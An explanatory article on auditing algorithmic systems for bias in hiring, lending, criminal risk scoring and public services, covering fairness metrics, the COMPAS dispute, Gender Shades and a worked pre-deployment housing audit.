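# Auditing AI systems for bias in hiring, lending and public services

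## What is a bias audit?

A bias audit is a structured test of whether a system that helps make decisions about people treats some groups worse than others. These are usually protected groups, whose members share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability. The system may be a machine-learning model, which derives its rules from patterns in past data, or a handwritten points score. Either the system's owner or an outsider can run the audit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points to recent laws in New York City, California and the European Union that require audits of AI systems or related assessments.

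Most of these systems sort people into those who get something and those who do not. An employer with four hundred applications for one post may buy software that scores them all, so that a recruiter reads only the top forty. A bank enters an applicant's income, debts and payment history into a credit model, which estimates the chance of repayment, and lends to people above a cut-off. A welfare office with more claims than its inspectors can check uses a model to select which to investigate, and in this case the favourable outcome is not being investigated. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) cites a welfare-fraud system in Rotterdam that was biased against immigrants and frequently labelled them as fraudsters. Often one company, the vendor, builds or sells the system and another organisation, the deployer, uses it to make decisions, so the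 people responsible for a decision may not know how the software calculated the score.

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) observes that almost any empirical study of an algorithm is now called an audit. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, under which an audit needs a specific system to assess, assessors who are separate from the team that built it, a stated expectation to measure it against, and the aim of holding somebody accountable. The expectation can be as vague as a list of principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule. Under that US rule of thumb, a group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who get the favourable decision) is a warning sign if it is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's rate.

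Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and co-author of the book *Auditing AI*, uses a narrower definition. In the Penn Engineering interview *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), Metaxa describes an AI audit as probing a system without direct access to its internals, unlike a financial audit, where the company has to hand over its records. This definition fits much academic and journalistic work, but it excludes the tests that companies run on their own systems. It probably also excludes most audits required by law, because, as Birhane and colleagues note, legal mandates typically assume an auditor under contract. The broader definition is more useful for hiring and lending.

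### How an audit differs from other checks

An accuracy test measures the share of cases that a model gets right, but a single figure for everybody can hide differences between groups. Suppose a credit model is right about 95 per cent of 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of whom belong to a minority. It could be right about 97 per cent of the majority and only 77 per cent of the minority. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, makes the general point that a model can be highly accurate on average while it systematically disadvantages particular groups. Even if accuracy were equal, the errors for one group could be mostly wrongful refusals and those for the other mostly wrongful approvals. Bias auditors therefore compare groups on decisions, errors or both, and they disagree about which comparison matters.

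An impact assessment forecasts who a system might harm and how. The developer or deployer writes it before the system goes live. For a welfare model, the assessors might note that claimants with a poor command of the language make more mistakes on forms and could attract more investigations, whereas an auditor would count the investigations. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds that an effective external audit, unlike an impact assessment, has to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. Hartmann and colleagues accept, however, that a bias test can form part of an impact assessment.

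Certification is a declaration that a system meets a standard. European law uses the related term "conformity assessment" for a check against legal requirements, which in some cases developers may carry out themselves. Whether a certificate is informative about bias depends on what the standard covers. Researchers and campaigners who audit a system usually start from a suspected harm rather than a standard, and they may find a serious disparity in a system that complies with every rule in force. An audit can supply evidence for a certificate, but a bad audit can lend credibility to an inadequate system, which *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) calls "audit washing".

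### How bias gets into a system

The best-known source of bias in AI systems is past decisions. Developers train models on records of those decisions, and if loan officers used to refuse people from certain districts, the records contain those refusals. Ferrara gives the example of a credit model that maximises profit and still denies loans to creditworthy minority applicants, because the training data encode historical redlining (the refusal of mortgages in neighbourhoods where minorities lived). A model trained to imitate the old decisions will imitate the prejudice in them. Training the model to predict repayment instead creates a different problem, because the lender has repayment records only for people it approved and so has no direct evidence that the people it refused would have paid.

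A sample may also leave people out. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited a job-matching service run by Barcelona's city council, using about 497,000 records, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force but did not appear in the records. A model trained on those records would have no examples of older candidates, and a tester who used the same records could not check how the model treated them.

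Deleting the column for race or sex does not prevent bias, because other columns carry the same information. These variables are called proxies, and they include a postcode in a segregated city, a first name, or a long gap in employment. Ferrara calls this approach, "fairness through unawareness", naive for this reason. Many proxies are also legitimate predictors. Education, for example, may correlate with sex and still bear on who can do the job. An auditor who treats every such correlation as bias may press for a correction that makes the model less useful, but one who ignores them all will miss real discrimination.

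Developers also choose what a model predicts, often for convenience. A welfare office may want to predict fraud but only have records of cases in which an inspector found something wrong. If inspectors used to check immigrants more closely, they will have found more wrong among them, and a model trained to predict what inspectors find will send them back to the same people. An employer who wants "good employees" might settle for predicting who "stayed at least three years", which counts against anyone who left because of a hostile manager or a sick child. These problems can occur even when the data contain no errors, because the recorded outcome is not what the organisation cares about.

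Finally, staff can introduce bias in the way they use the output. At the Barcelona service, an analyst turned each employer's wishes into filters and keywords, ran the search on a vendor's platform and picked a shortlist from the results. The available filters included age and gender. Galdón-Clavell found no record of which keywords analysts had chosen or why they had passed over particular candidates, and the vendor did not disclose how its matching worked. Vecchione and colleagues describe a similar gap between how a vendor says its product should be used and how people use it, in this case for face recognition. When the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's product, it got 28 false matches to police mugshots. Amazon objected that it recommended a confidence threshold of 99 per cent for public safety, while the group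 had used the default of 80 per cent. Vecchione and colleagues also cite research showing that judges follow the recommendations of risk-scoring tools inconsistently, which can skew outcomes by race and age however good the scores are. They conclude that auditors should test systems as they are actually used, not under ideal conditions. The Barcelona case supports them, since an auditor who looked only at the vendor's software would have missed the analysts' choices of filters, keywords and candidates.

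### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Auditors have borrowed two definitions of discrimination from the law. The first, disparate treatment, which European lawyers call direct discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Examples include a landlord who rejects a Black applicant but accepts an otherwise identical white one, and a recruiter who sets an age filter to exclude anyone over fifty.

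Disparate impact, called indirect discrimination in Europe, occurs when a neutral rule harms one protected group more than others without sufficient justification. For example, an employer might require five years of unbroken employment from every applicant. Where women take most of the parental leave, this rule will exclude more women than men, even if nobody intended it to. The employer can argue that the job requires the rule, and a court would then weigh that need against the harm. In the United States, the doctrine's place in federal enforcement has been in dispute since 2025.

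A gap in selection rates does not by itself establish disparate impact in the legal sense, because it does not show whether the practice behind it is justified. Auditors test for disparate treatment by changing a person's protected trait, keeping everything else fixed and checking whether the decision changes. They test for disparate impact by comparing outcomes across whole groups. A system that passes one test may fail the other. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and marks it down on another, so that the effects cancel and the overall rates are equal, even though members of the group are still judged by a different logic from everyone else. Ferrara also counts reliance on proxies as unequal treatment, which is a broader notion than deliberately treating someone worse.

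### Who carries out an audit

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the company. Internal ("first-party") audits are done by the company's own staff, who in principle can see the code and the data and can get problems fixed. They rarely publish their findings, but in 2018 the press reported that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

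In a commissioned ("second-party") audit, the company pays an outsider to examine its system. Two researchers, Wilson and Mislove, examined the code of pymetrics, a firm that screens job candidates, and tested how it performed on deliberately biased data. The consultancy ORCAA instead relied on documents and interviews to review HireVue, another screening firm. The two reports could both be called audits, although the work had little in common.

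Independent ("third-party") auditors have no contract with the company and do not need its consent. The newsroom ProPublica, for example, analysed a score that courts used to predict reoffending and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at a higher rate than white defendants. These auditors often have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs to a system and see its outputs but cannot inspect its code, data or internal workings. Costanza-Chock said in a Marketplace radio interview, *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, that internal teams do not disclose what they find, paid outsiders almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, and the auditors who are free to publish have the least access.

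Labels such as "internal" and "third-party" can mislead. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal", which groups a hired consultancy with the company's own staff. Pymetrics marketed a study it had commissioned as a "third-party audit", and many researchers objected in an open letter because the company had funded the work and several of its employees were co-authors. Knowing who paid for an audit and who could veto its publication is more useful than the label for judging how far to trust the result.

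### From paired tests to Gender Shades

Bias audits predate the software they now test. Vecchione and colleagues recount that in the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination when no civil-rights statute forbade it and they could rely only on persuasion. By the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development was sponsoring large studies of landlords and sellers across the country. These studies used paired tests, in which two testers, one Black and one white but otherwise closely matched, approach the same landlord and record how the landlord treats them. A consistent difference in treatment across many visits is evidence of discrimination.

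No two testers match perfectly, however, and one who expects hostility may provoke it. Researchers therefore moved towards written applications, where they control every word. In the best-known study of this kind, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four fictitious résumés each, and found that equivalent applicants got markedly fewer callbacks when their names suggested they were Black.

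In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed testing online platforms as earlier researchers had tested landlords and employers. Their opening case was SABRE, American Airlines' flight-booking system, which listed the airline's own flights ahead of better ones until US regulators intervened. In 1984 the regulators required such systems to reveal their ranking criteria on request. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough. They argued that no program contains an explicit instruction to discriminate, and that a harmful pattern may arise only when the code meets a particular set of data. They described five audit designs: reading the code, collecting results from real users, sending automated queries, creating fake accounts, and recruiting people as testers, which they thought the most promising. They also saw that the politics would change,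 because the housing studies had estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an algorithm audit targets one named company, which has good reason to resist.

Four years later, in *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Face++ that labels a photographed face as male or female. In two existing test collections they examined, 79.6 and 86.2 per cent of the people had lighter skin, so they built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale. The table gives the error rates in per cent.

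| System | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A vendor could truthfully have advertised the Microsoft product as 94 per cent accurate. Because the European portraits tended to be sharper, which might have explained the pattern of errors, Buolamwini and Gebru also checked the South African portraits alone. These were of comparable quality and included people of both lighter and darker skin. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors in this group were on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru were more cautious about the cause, allowing that skin tone might be correlated with facial features or styles of dress that were rare in the companies' training data.

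Gender Shades measured how well a product worked for different people. It was not a paired test, in which researchers change one trait and hold the rest fixed, and Vecchione and colleagues regard what it measured as a different kind of problem from the discriminatory treatment that the housing studies looked for. The audited companies did respond. *Saving Face* (Raji and colleagues, 2020) found that on the same task the gap between the best- and worst-served groups was down to 0.25 percentage points at Microsoft and 0.5 at Amazon, which had also faced a public audit. At Clarifai, which had not, the gap was 19.1 points. Large gaps remained on other face-analysis tasks. A comparison of a few companies cannot establish why, but Raji and colleagues suspected that outside audits may push companies to repair only the tasks on which someone has publicly tested them.

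## Which measure of unfairness should an audit use?

Gender Shades compared error rates, and the four-fifths rule compares selection rates. Auditors can compare several other quantities too, and a system may look fair on one and unfair on another. A made-up lender shows how. It receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. In group A 800 applicants would repay a loan, and in group B 500 would. These shares, 80 and 50 per cent, are the groups' base rates. The lender uses an imperfect model to decide, with these results:

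| | A, would repay | A, would default | B, would repay | B, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 720 | 80 | 450 | 50 |
| Refused | 80 | 120 | 50 | 450 |

A real lender could not fill in the bottom row, since it has no repayment records for people it refused.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The lender's selection rates are 800 / 1,000 = 0.80 for A and 500 / 1,000 = 0.50 for B. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, or 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625. This is below 0.8, so the lender fails the four-fifths rule.

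A low ratio can also arise by chance, especially in small groups. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore count a disparity as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. They use a two-sample z-test. If s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and q the selection rate of both groups pooled together, then

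z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ q(1 − q)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate. A z of 1.96 or more is conventionally considered significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about one time in twenty. For the lender, q is 1,300 / 2,000 = 0.65 and z is about 14, so chance is not a credible explanation.

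The ratio and the test flag different disparities. If an employer selects 30 of 1,000 men and 20 of 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.67 but z is only 1.4. With 100,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50 and 49 per cent, z is 4.5 but the ratio is 0.98. An auditor who uses both can still miss some disparities. Approval rates of 98 and 80 per cent give a ratio of 0.82, which passes, even though the second group is refused ten times as often. Pooling jobs can also hide a disparity, so Bommasani and colleagues calculate the ratio separately for each job.

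Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that the four-fifths rule is not a legal test of discrimination. They call it crude and worry about developers who build a model to pass it. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines that the four-fifths rule comes from, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Researchers still use the four-fifths rule by convention, and it has one major practical advantage, which is that an auditor can apply it without knowing whether any of the decisions were right.

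### Error rates, precision and calibration

The other common measures depend on whether the decisions were right. The true positive rate, the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender approves, is 720 / 800 = 0.90 in group A and 450 / 500 = 0.90 in group B. The false positive rate, the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves, is 80 / 200 = 0.40 in A and 50 / 500 = 0.10 in B. Computer scientists call it "equal opportunity" when the groups have the same true positive rate, and "equalized odds" when they have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Many audits also report the false negative rate, which is one minus the true positive rate.

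Precision, the share of approved applicants who repay, is 0.9 in both groups (720 of 800 and 450 of 500). Equal precision is also called "predictive parity".

Calibration is a property of scores rather than of the decisions based on them. Scores are calibrated across groups if, among people with the same score, the same share repays in each group. Suppose the lender's model gave every approved applicant a 90 per cent chance of repaying, every refused applicant in A a 40 per cent chance and every refused applicant in B a 10 per cent chance, and that the lender approved anyone with at least 60 per cent. Those scores match the repayment rates in the table, so they are calibrated. Chouldechova (2017) explains in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibrated scores can still lead to unequal precision, because the people above the cut-off may have mostly very high scores in one group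 and mostly middling ones in the other.

| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approved / all applicants | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | approved and would repay / would repay | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | approved and would default / would default | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Precision | approved and would repay / approved | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The lender has a reasonable defence, because it held everybody to the same cut-off, its scores were accurate, and creditworthy applicants had the same chance of a loan in either group. Group B can object that it got 300 fewer loans. Group A could also complain, because 40 per cent of its refused applicants would have repaid, compared with 10 per cent in group B.

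### Why the measures conflict

A better model would not necessarily settle the argument. The number of approved applicants who repay equals the number of approvals times precision, and it also equals the number of creditworthy applicants times the true positive rate. It follows that

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate / precision

If precision and the true positive rate are the same in both groups, they cancel out and the impact ratio equals the ratio of the base rates, 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. This lender therefore cannot pass the four-fifths rule while keeping both measures equal, no matter how good its model is.

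Chouldechova derived a similar identity for the false positive rate. With p as the base rate,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

For group A this gives 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.40, and for group B 1 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.10. A's false positive rate is four times B's only because the first factor, the odds of repaying, differs between the groups. To lower A's rate to 0.10 without refusing more creditworthy people, the lender would have to approve 720 people who repay and 20 who do not. Precision would then be 97 per cent in A and 90 per cent in B.

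Equal selection rates have a drawback too, because they force the lender to make errors. If it approves 800 people in each group, at least 300 borrowers in B will default, because only 500 people there would repay. If it approves 500 in each, it turns away at least 300 creditworthy people in A. A rate between those two spreads the errors over both groups, but they still total at least 300, even if the lender knows exactly who will repay. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) cites a general theorem that when base rates differ, a classifier that selects both groups at the same rate must make large errors on at least one of them.

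A second well-known result concerns scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not. They proved that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have the same base rate.

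A short argument from averages shows why. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) uses it too. If scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate, which is 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B. Suppose that in both groups the average score is x for people who would repay and y for people who would default. Then 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8 and 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means that the model gives everyone who would repay a score of 1 and everyone who would default a score of 0. The lender's scores fall well short of this, since people who would default have an average score of 0.60 in A and 0.18 in B.

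Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the three conditions can hold together, even approximately, only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) relaxed the error-rate condition further, requiring only a weighted sum of the error rates to match across groups, and still found this hard to reconcile with calibration.

Smola and Smola trace the dispute over fairness measures to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed rival definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and found that the definitions could not all be satisfied at once. Their own theorem is broader and does not require unequal base rates. It shows that if two groups' data differ in any way, a model can satisfy every criterion on a finite list and still violate one that is not on it. This may matter less in practice than it sounds, because many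 of the leftover differences harm nobody. But it means that no auditor can certify a system as fair in general by running any list of tests, however long.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became a public controversy in 2016 over COMPAS, a reoffending score from 1 to 10 that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters used a public-records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. They kept the people scored before trial, matched them to court and jail records, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk", partly because Northpointe's guide said that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies.

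A "positive" here is a prediction of reoffending, so a false positive harms the defendant, whereas in the loan example it got somebody a loan. These percentages follow from ProPublica's counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51 | 39 |
| Rated higher risk | 59 | 35 |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again (false positive rate) | 45 | 23 |
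| Rated low risk, among those arrested again (false negative rate) | 28 | 48 |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk (precision) | 63 | 59 |

ProPublica emphasised the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who were not arrested again were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk, and white defendants who were arrested again were more likely than black ones to have been labelled low risk. Northpointe responded with the last row. Defendants labelled higher risk were arrested again at about the same rate in both groups, and the company argued that this was the proper test.

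Chouldechova reanalysed the data and found that both sides had calculated correctly. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, and its precision was about equal at cut-offs of 4 and above, but its error rates were unequal at every cut-off. Some imbalance was unavoidable because 51 per cent of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39 per cent of white defendants. Chouldechova also calculated that if a court lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while holding precision at the white level, it would miss about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend, up from 28 per cent.

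The identity does not explain the whole gap. If precision and true positive rates had been equal for both groups, the difference in base rates would have made the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one, but the observed ratio was 1.9. Criminal records do not fully account for the gap either. Chouldechova found that, among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a high-risk label compared with white defendants, and 1.7 times the odds after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

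Two complications have received less attention. The risk scores were calibrated by race but not by sex. ProPublica found that 47.5 per cent of women rated high risk reoffended, compared with 61.2 per cent of men. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found that a processing error in ProPublica's data had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting the error changes precision, the measure Northpointe relied on, but barely changes the error rates ProPublica criticised.

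### How an auditor can choose

An audit can start by considering who is hurt by each kind of error. Refusing a loan to an applicant who would have repaid it can cost them a home or a business, so the true positive rate is an obvious candidate for lending. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) gives this rationale for equal opportunity: people often care more about wrongly denying somebody a chance than about giving one undeservedly. When a system selects people for detention or a fraud investigation, the worst error is selecting somebody who has done nothing wrong, and the false positive rate measures how often that happens.

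Chouldechova quantifies the connection with a hypothetical sentencing policy that gives defendants rated high-risk the maximum term and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the racial gap in average sentence equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two terms. With the COMPAS rates and a twelve-month difference between the terms, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white ones.

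The same error can have the opposite effect in another setting. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets extra support. A high score may then be a benefit, and a false negative may be the more worrying error. In lending, a false positive both helps and harms the borrower, who gets the loan but then defaults, pays penalties and has a damaged credit record for years. Group A's false positive rate of 0.40 is therefore not pure favouritism.

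The choice of measure is also limited by what the auditor can observe. The imaginary lender would know only that 720 of its 800 borrowers in A and 450 of its 500 in B had repaid. From this it can calculate the impact ratio and precision, but not the true or false positive rates, which also depend on whether the people it refused would have repaid. An auditor who wants those rates has to estimate them, or persuade the lender to approve some applicants at random and see whether they repay. Employers have the same problem, since they never see how rejected candidates would have performed. This is one reason hiring audits rely on selection rates. Chouldechova gives another: law or policy may call for employers and colleges to admit groups in equal proportion, an aim that is hard to justify for predictions of crime.

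The recorded outcome may itself be biased, yet every measure in this section except the selection rate and the impact ratio treats it as the truth. COMPAS was tested against arrests, but many crimes never lead to one. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If police catch one group's offenders more often, much as welfare inspectors find more problems among the people they check most, a score can appear calibrated when it overstates that group's risk. The same problem arises when a health system predicts a patient's costs as a stand-in for illness. In the loan example, suppose the lender had written off late payers sooner in B than in A, and 25 of B's 50 recorded defaulters would have paid in the end. True precision in B would then be 95 per cent, and the equal figures of 90 per cent would hide the stricter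 standard applied to B.

Auditors need evidence from outside the data set to detect this kind of bias, because no formula reveals it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampled hiring data appeared to reach parity on the traditional measures, while data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10 per cent. Where an auditor has good reason to distrust the recorded outcome, selection rates or paired tests are a better basis than error rates, and using a less biased outcome measure is better still. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) mentions that some developers predict arrests for violent offences rather than minor ones, because researchers think the violent-offence records are less distorted.

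An auditor should choose a main measure before seeing the results, because there is nearly always some measure that makes a system look good. Publishing the counts of right and wrong decisions for each group also lets readers calculate the other measures themselves. ProPublica's critics, for example, used the data it had released.

### The case against parity measures

Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt that auditors should equalise error rates. In their view, a fair decision-maker estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and applies one cut-off to everybody. The lender in the example does this, yet its false positive rates are 0.40 and 0.10. Discrimination happens at the cut-off, where a biased lender would demand more of one group than of the other. Error rates average over everyone on either side of the cut-off, so they depend heavily on how many people in each group are low,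 borderline or high risk. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

The paper uses estimates of violent reoffending in Broward County to illustrate the harm of equalising false positive rates. If the right policy is to detain anyone with at least a 25 per cent risk, equal false positive rates would require a cut-off of 17 per cent for white defendants and 31 per cent for Black defendants. (The paper's sentence attaches these figures to the wrong groups, but its explanation makes the direction clear.) Some white defendants would go to jail at a risk for which Black defendants went free, and there would be more crime in Black neighbourhoods, where most victims of the released Black defendants would live.

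Making a model worse can also produce parity. When Corbett-Davies and Goel made the risk estimates for Black defendants less precise, that group's false positive rate fell. It matched the white rate once the estimates were barely better than guesswork, with a 57 per cent chance of ranking a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender, down from 76 per cent. A police crackdown on minor drug offences could also lower the rate, by bringing in many low-risk Black defendants whom judges would release, while making life worse for Black people.

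Calibration can also miss unfair treatment. If the lender ignored everything it knew about individuals in group B and gave each of them the group's average, 50 per cent, the scores would be calibrated, because half of B would repay. But with a cut-off of 60 per cent, the lender would refuse all 1,000, including the 450 good borrowers its old model had found. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, which also ignores an applicant's own income and credit history.

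Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, concludes that equal false positive rates do not measure any aspect of fairness. Other philosophers disagree. David Gray Grant has defended equalized odds as a requirement of fairness. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) disputes the main argument for the rival measure, calibration, which is that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone. Calibration for one grouping cannot guarantee this, because each person belongs to many groups. For example, a Black woman's COMPAS score of 7 could be calibrated for her race and still exaggerate her risk. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that a breach of calibration is unfair in some cases but not in others, and that nobody can generalise from a single persuasive example.

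Kleinberg and colleagues observe that people who will not reoffend have done nothing to deserve higher risk scores than their counterparts in another group. Infra-marginality explains how this difference can arise without a double standard, but people are still wrongly detained. The single cut-off is also only as fair as the risk estimates it is applied to. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that biased arrest records can corrupt those estimates and that there is no easy remedy.

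The critics seem right that unequal error rates are weak evidence of discrimination on their own. An auditor who finds them should also check whether people near the cut-off face the same standard, whether the model ignores useful information about one group, and how the organisation recorded the outcome. The rates are still useful because they measure how a system's mistakes are spread across groups, which a city council or a court may reasonably care about even when nobody has discriminated.

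In a 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues propose weighing the consequences of each policy directly. They show that a college that wants both well-prepared students and a diverse class can end up with less of both if it adopts one of several popular fairness criteria as a rule. An auditor using their approach needs an agreed value for each kind of benefit and error, but they accept that people disagree about those values in cases like admissions. An outside auditor has no authority to settle such a disagreement and can at most state which errors the audit counted as harmful, and to whom.

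## How is an audit carried out before a system is used?

An organisation that has not yet launched a system has the authority to decide which errors matter most and to refuse to go ahead if the system makes too many of them. Suppose a city receives 12,000 applications a year for 600 subsidised flats. Its housing officers have time to interview 1,200 households, and they currently interview them in the order they applied. A vendor offers a model that ranks applicants by their risk of becoming homeless within a year, so that the officers could interview the 1,200 it ranks highest instead. The city has not signed the contract, and its auditor works outside the housing department.

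### The decision and the process around it

The auditor begins by writing down what the model would decide. Here it would decide who gets an interview, while the officers would still choose who gets a flat. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* recommends starting from the ways people could get hurt, and collecting these in non-technical discussions with experts and affected communities. A tenants' group might point out that families who lose their homes often sleep on relatives' sofas and never enter a shelter. If the city later wanted to use the same scores to predict which tenants will fall behind on rent, it would need a separate audit, because a high score would then hurt people instead of helping them.

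Next, the auditor follows an application from the form to the offer of a home. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) recommends interviewing the people who build a system, because decisions that look sensible separately can cause harm together. In the city, a clerk who types up paper forms may skip the optional fields to save time, and the vendor's engineers may have programmed the model to treat a blank field as "no problem". Each choice is defensible, but together they move people who apply on paper down the list.

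How staff read the output also matters. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* gives the example of a hiring tool whose users mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results, so an auditor has to take the page break into account when defining "selected". If the housing officers tended to stop at the 800th name because the flats had run out, the auditor would have to test the top 800.

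The auditor uses this map to list what could go wrong at each step, how likely it is and how much damage it would do. Raji and colleagues borrow this method, called failure modes and effects analysis, from safety engineering. A blank field on a paper form is both likely and serious, so the auditor tests it early. A misspelt street name is more common but probably harmless.

### Groups, measures and data

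The city decides to compare applicants by race, sex, age and disability, and by combinations of these, such as older disabled women, since a model can work well for two groups and badly for the people who belong to both. The worst error is to overlook a household that is about to lose its home, so the main measure is the true positive rate, which here means the share of such households that the model ranks high enough for an interview. The auditor adds the impact ratio as a second measure because it does not depend on homelessness records. Raji and colleagues argue that choosing between reducing false positives and reducing false negatives requires stating the organisation's values, which is a good reason for the city council to approve the measures.

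The auditor then examines the data, with the help of two standard documents. A datasheet describes how a data set was collected and whom it covers, and a model card describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups. Raji and colleagues worked through the example of a smile detector for photo booths. Its training photographs were fairly balanced by sex, but 78 per cent of the people in them were aged 45 or under.

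Suppose the housing vendor trained its model on records from three larger cities and counted a household as homeless if it entered a shelter. The auditor compares the households in those records with the city's own applicants, and checks that the city records income in the same way as the other three. The shelter definition is a harder problem because it leaves out families who are sleeping on other people's sofas. If local schools keep a list of pupils without a fixed address, the auditor can use it to check whether the model overlooks their families.

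### Pass marks and tests

The auditor sets the pass marks, like the measures, before running any tests. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to parity is close enough. Safety engineers usually define a level of risk that they will tolerate, but there was no agreed equivalent for fairness. The city has to choose its own figures, and it settles on three:

- an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for every group
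- true positive rates within ten percentage points of each other
- no applicant dropping more than 500 places because of one blank optional field.

The main test uses held-out data, which are records that the vendor did not use to build the model. A model can partly memorise its training records, so its performance on them is a poor guide to its performance on new applicants. The city has 4,000 old applications from households that it did not house, and it knows which of those households entered a shelter within a year. It has to leave out the households it did house, since nobody knows whether they would have entered a shelter without a flat. The auditor runs the model on the 4,000 applications and looks at the 400 it ranks highest, the same share as in real use.

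| | Disabled applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 800 | 3,200 |
| Entered a shelter | 120 | 280 |
| Ranked in the top 400 | 60 | 340 |
| Ranked in the top 400 and entered a shelter | 42 | 168 |

The model fails on both measures. It selects 7.5 per cent of disabled applicants and 10.6 per cent of other applicants, a ratio of 0.71, and it identifies 35 per cent of the disabled applicants who became homeless, compared with 60 per cent of the others. Disabled applicants were more likely to enter a shelter (15 per cent against 9 per cent), so different base rates do not justify the gap. The auditor finds that the model relies heavily on rent arrears. A benefits office pays many disabled tenants' rent straight to the landlord, so these tenants rarely build up arrears and lose their homes for other reasons, such as a long stay in hospital.

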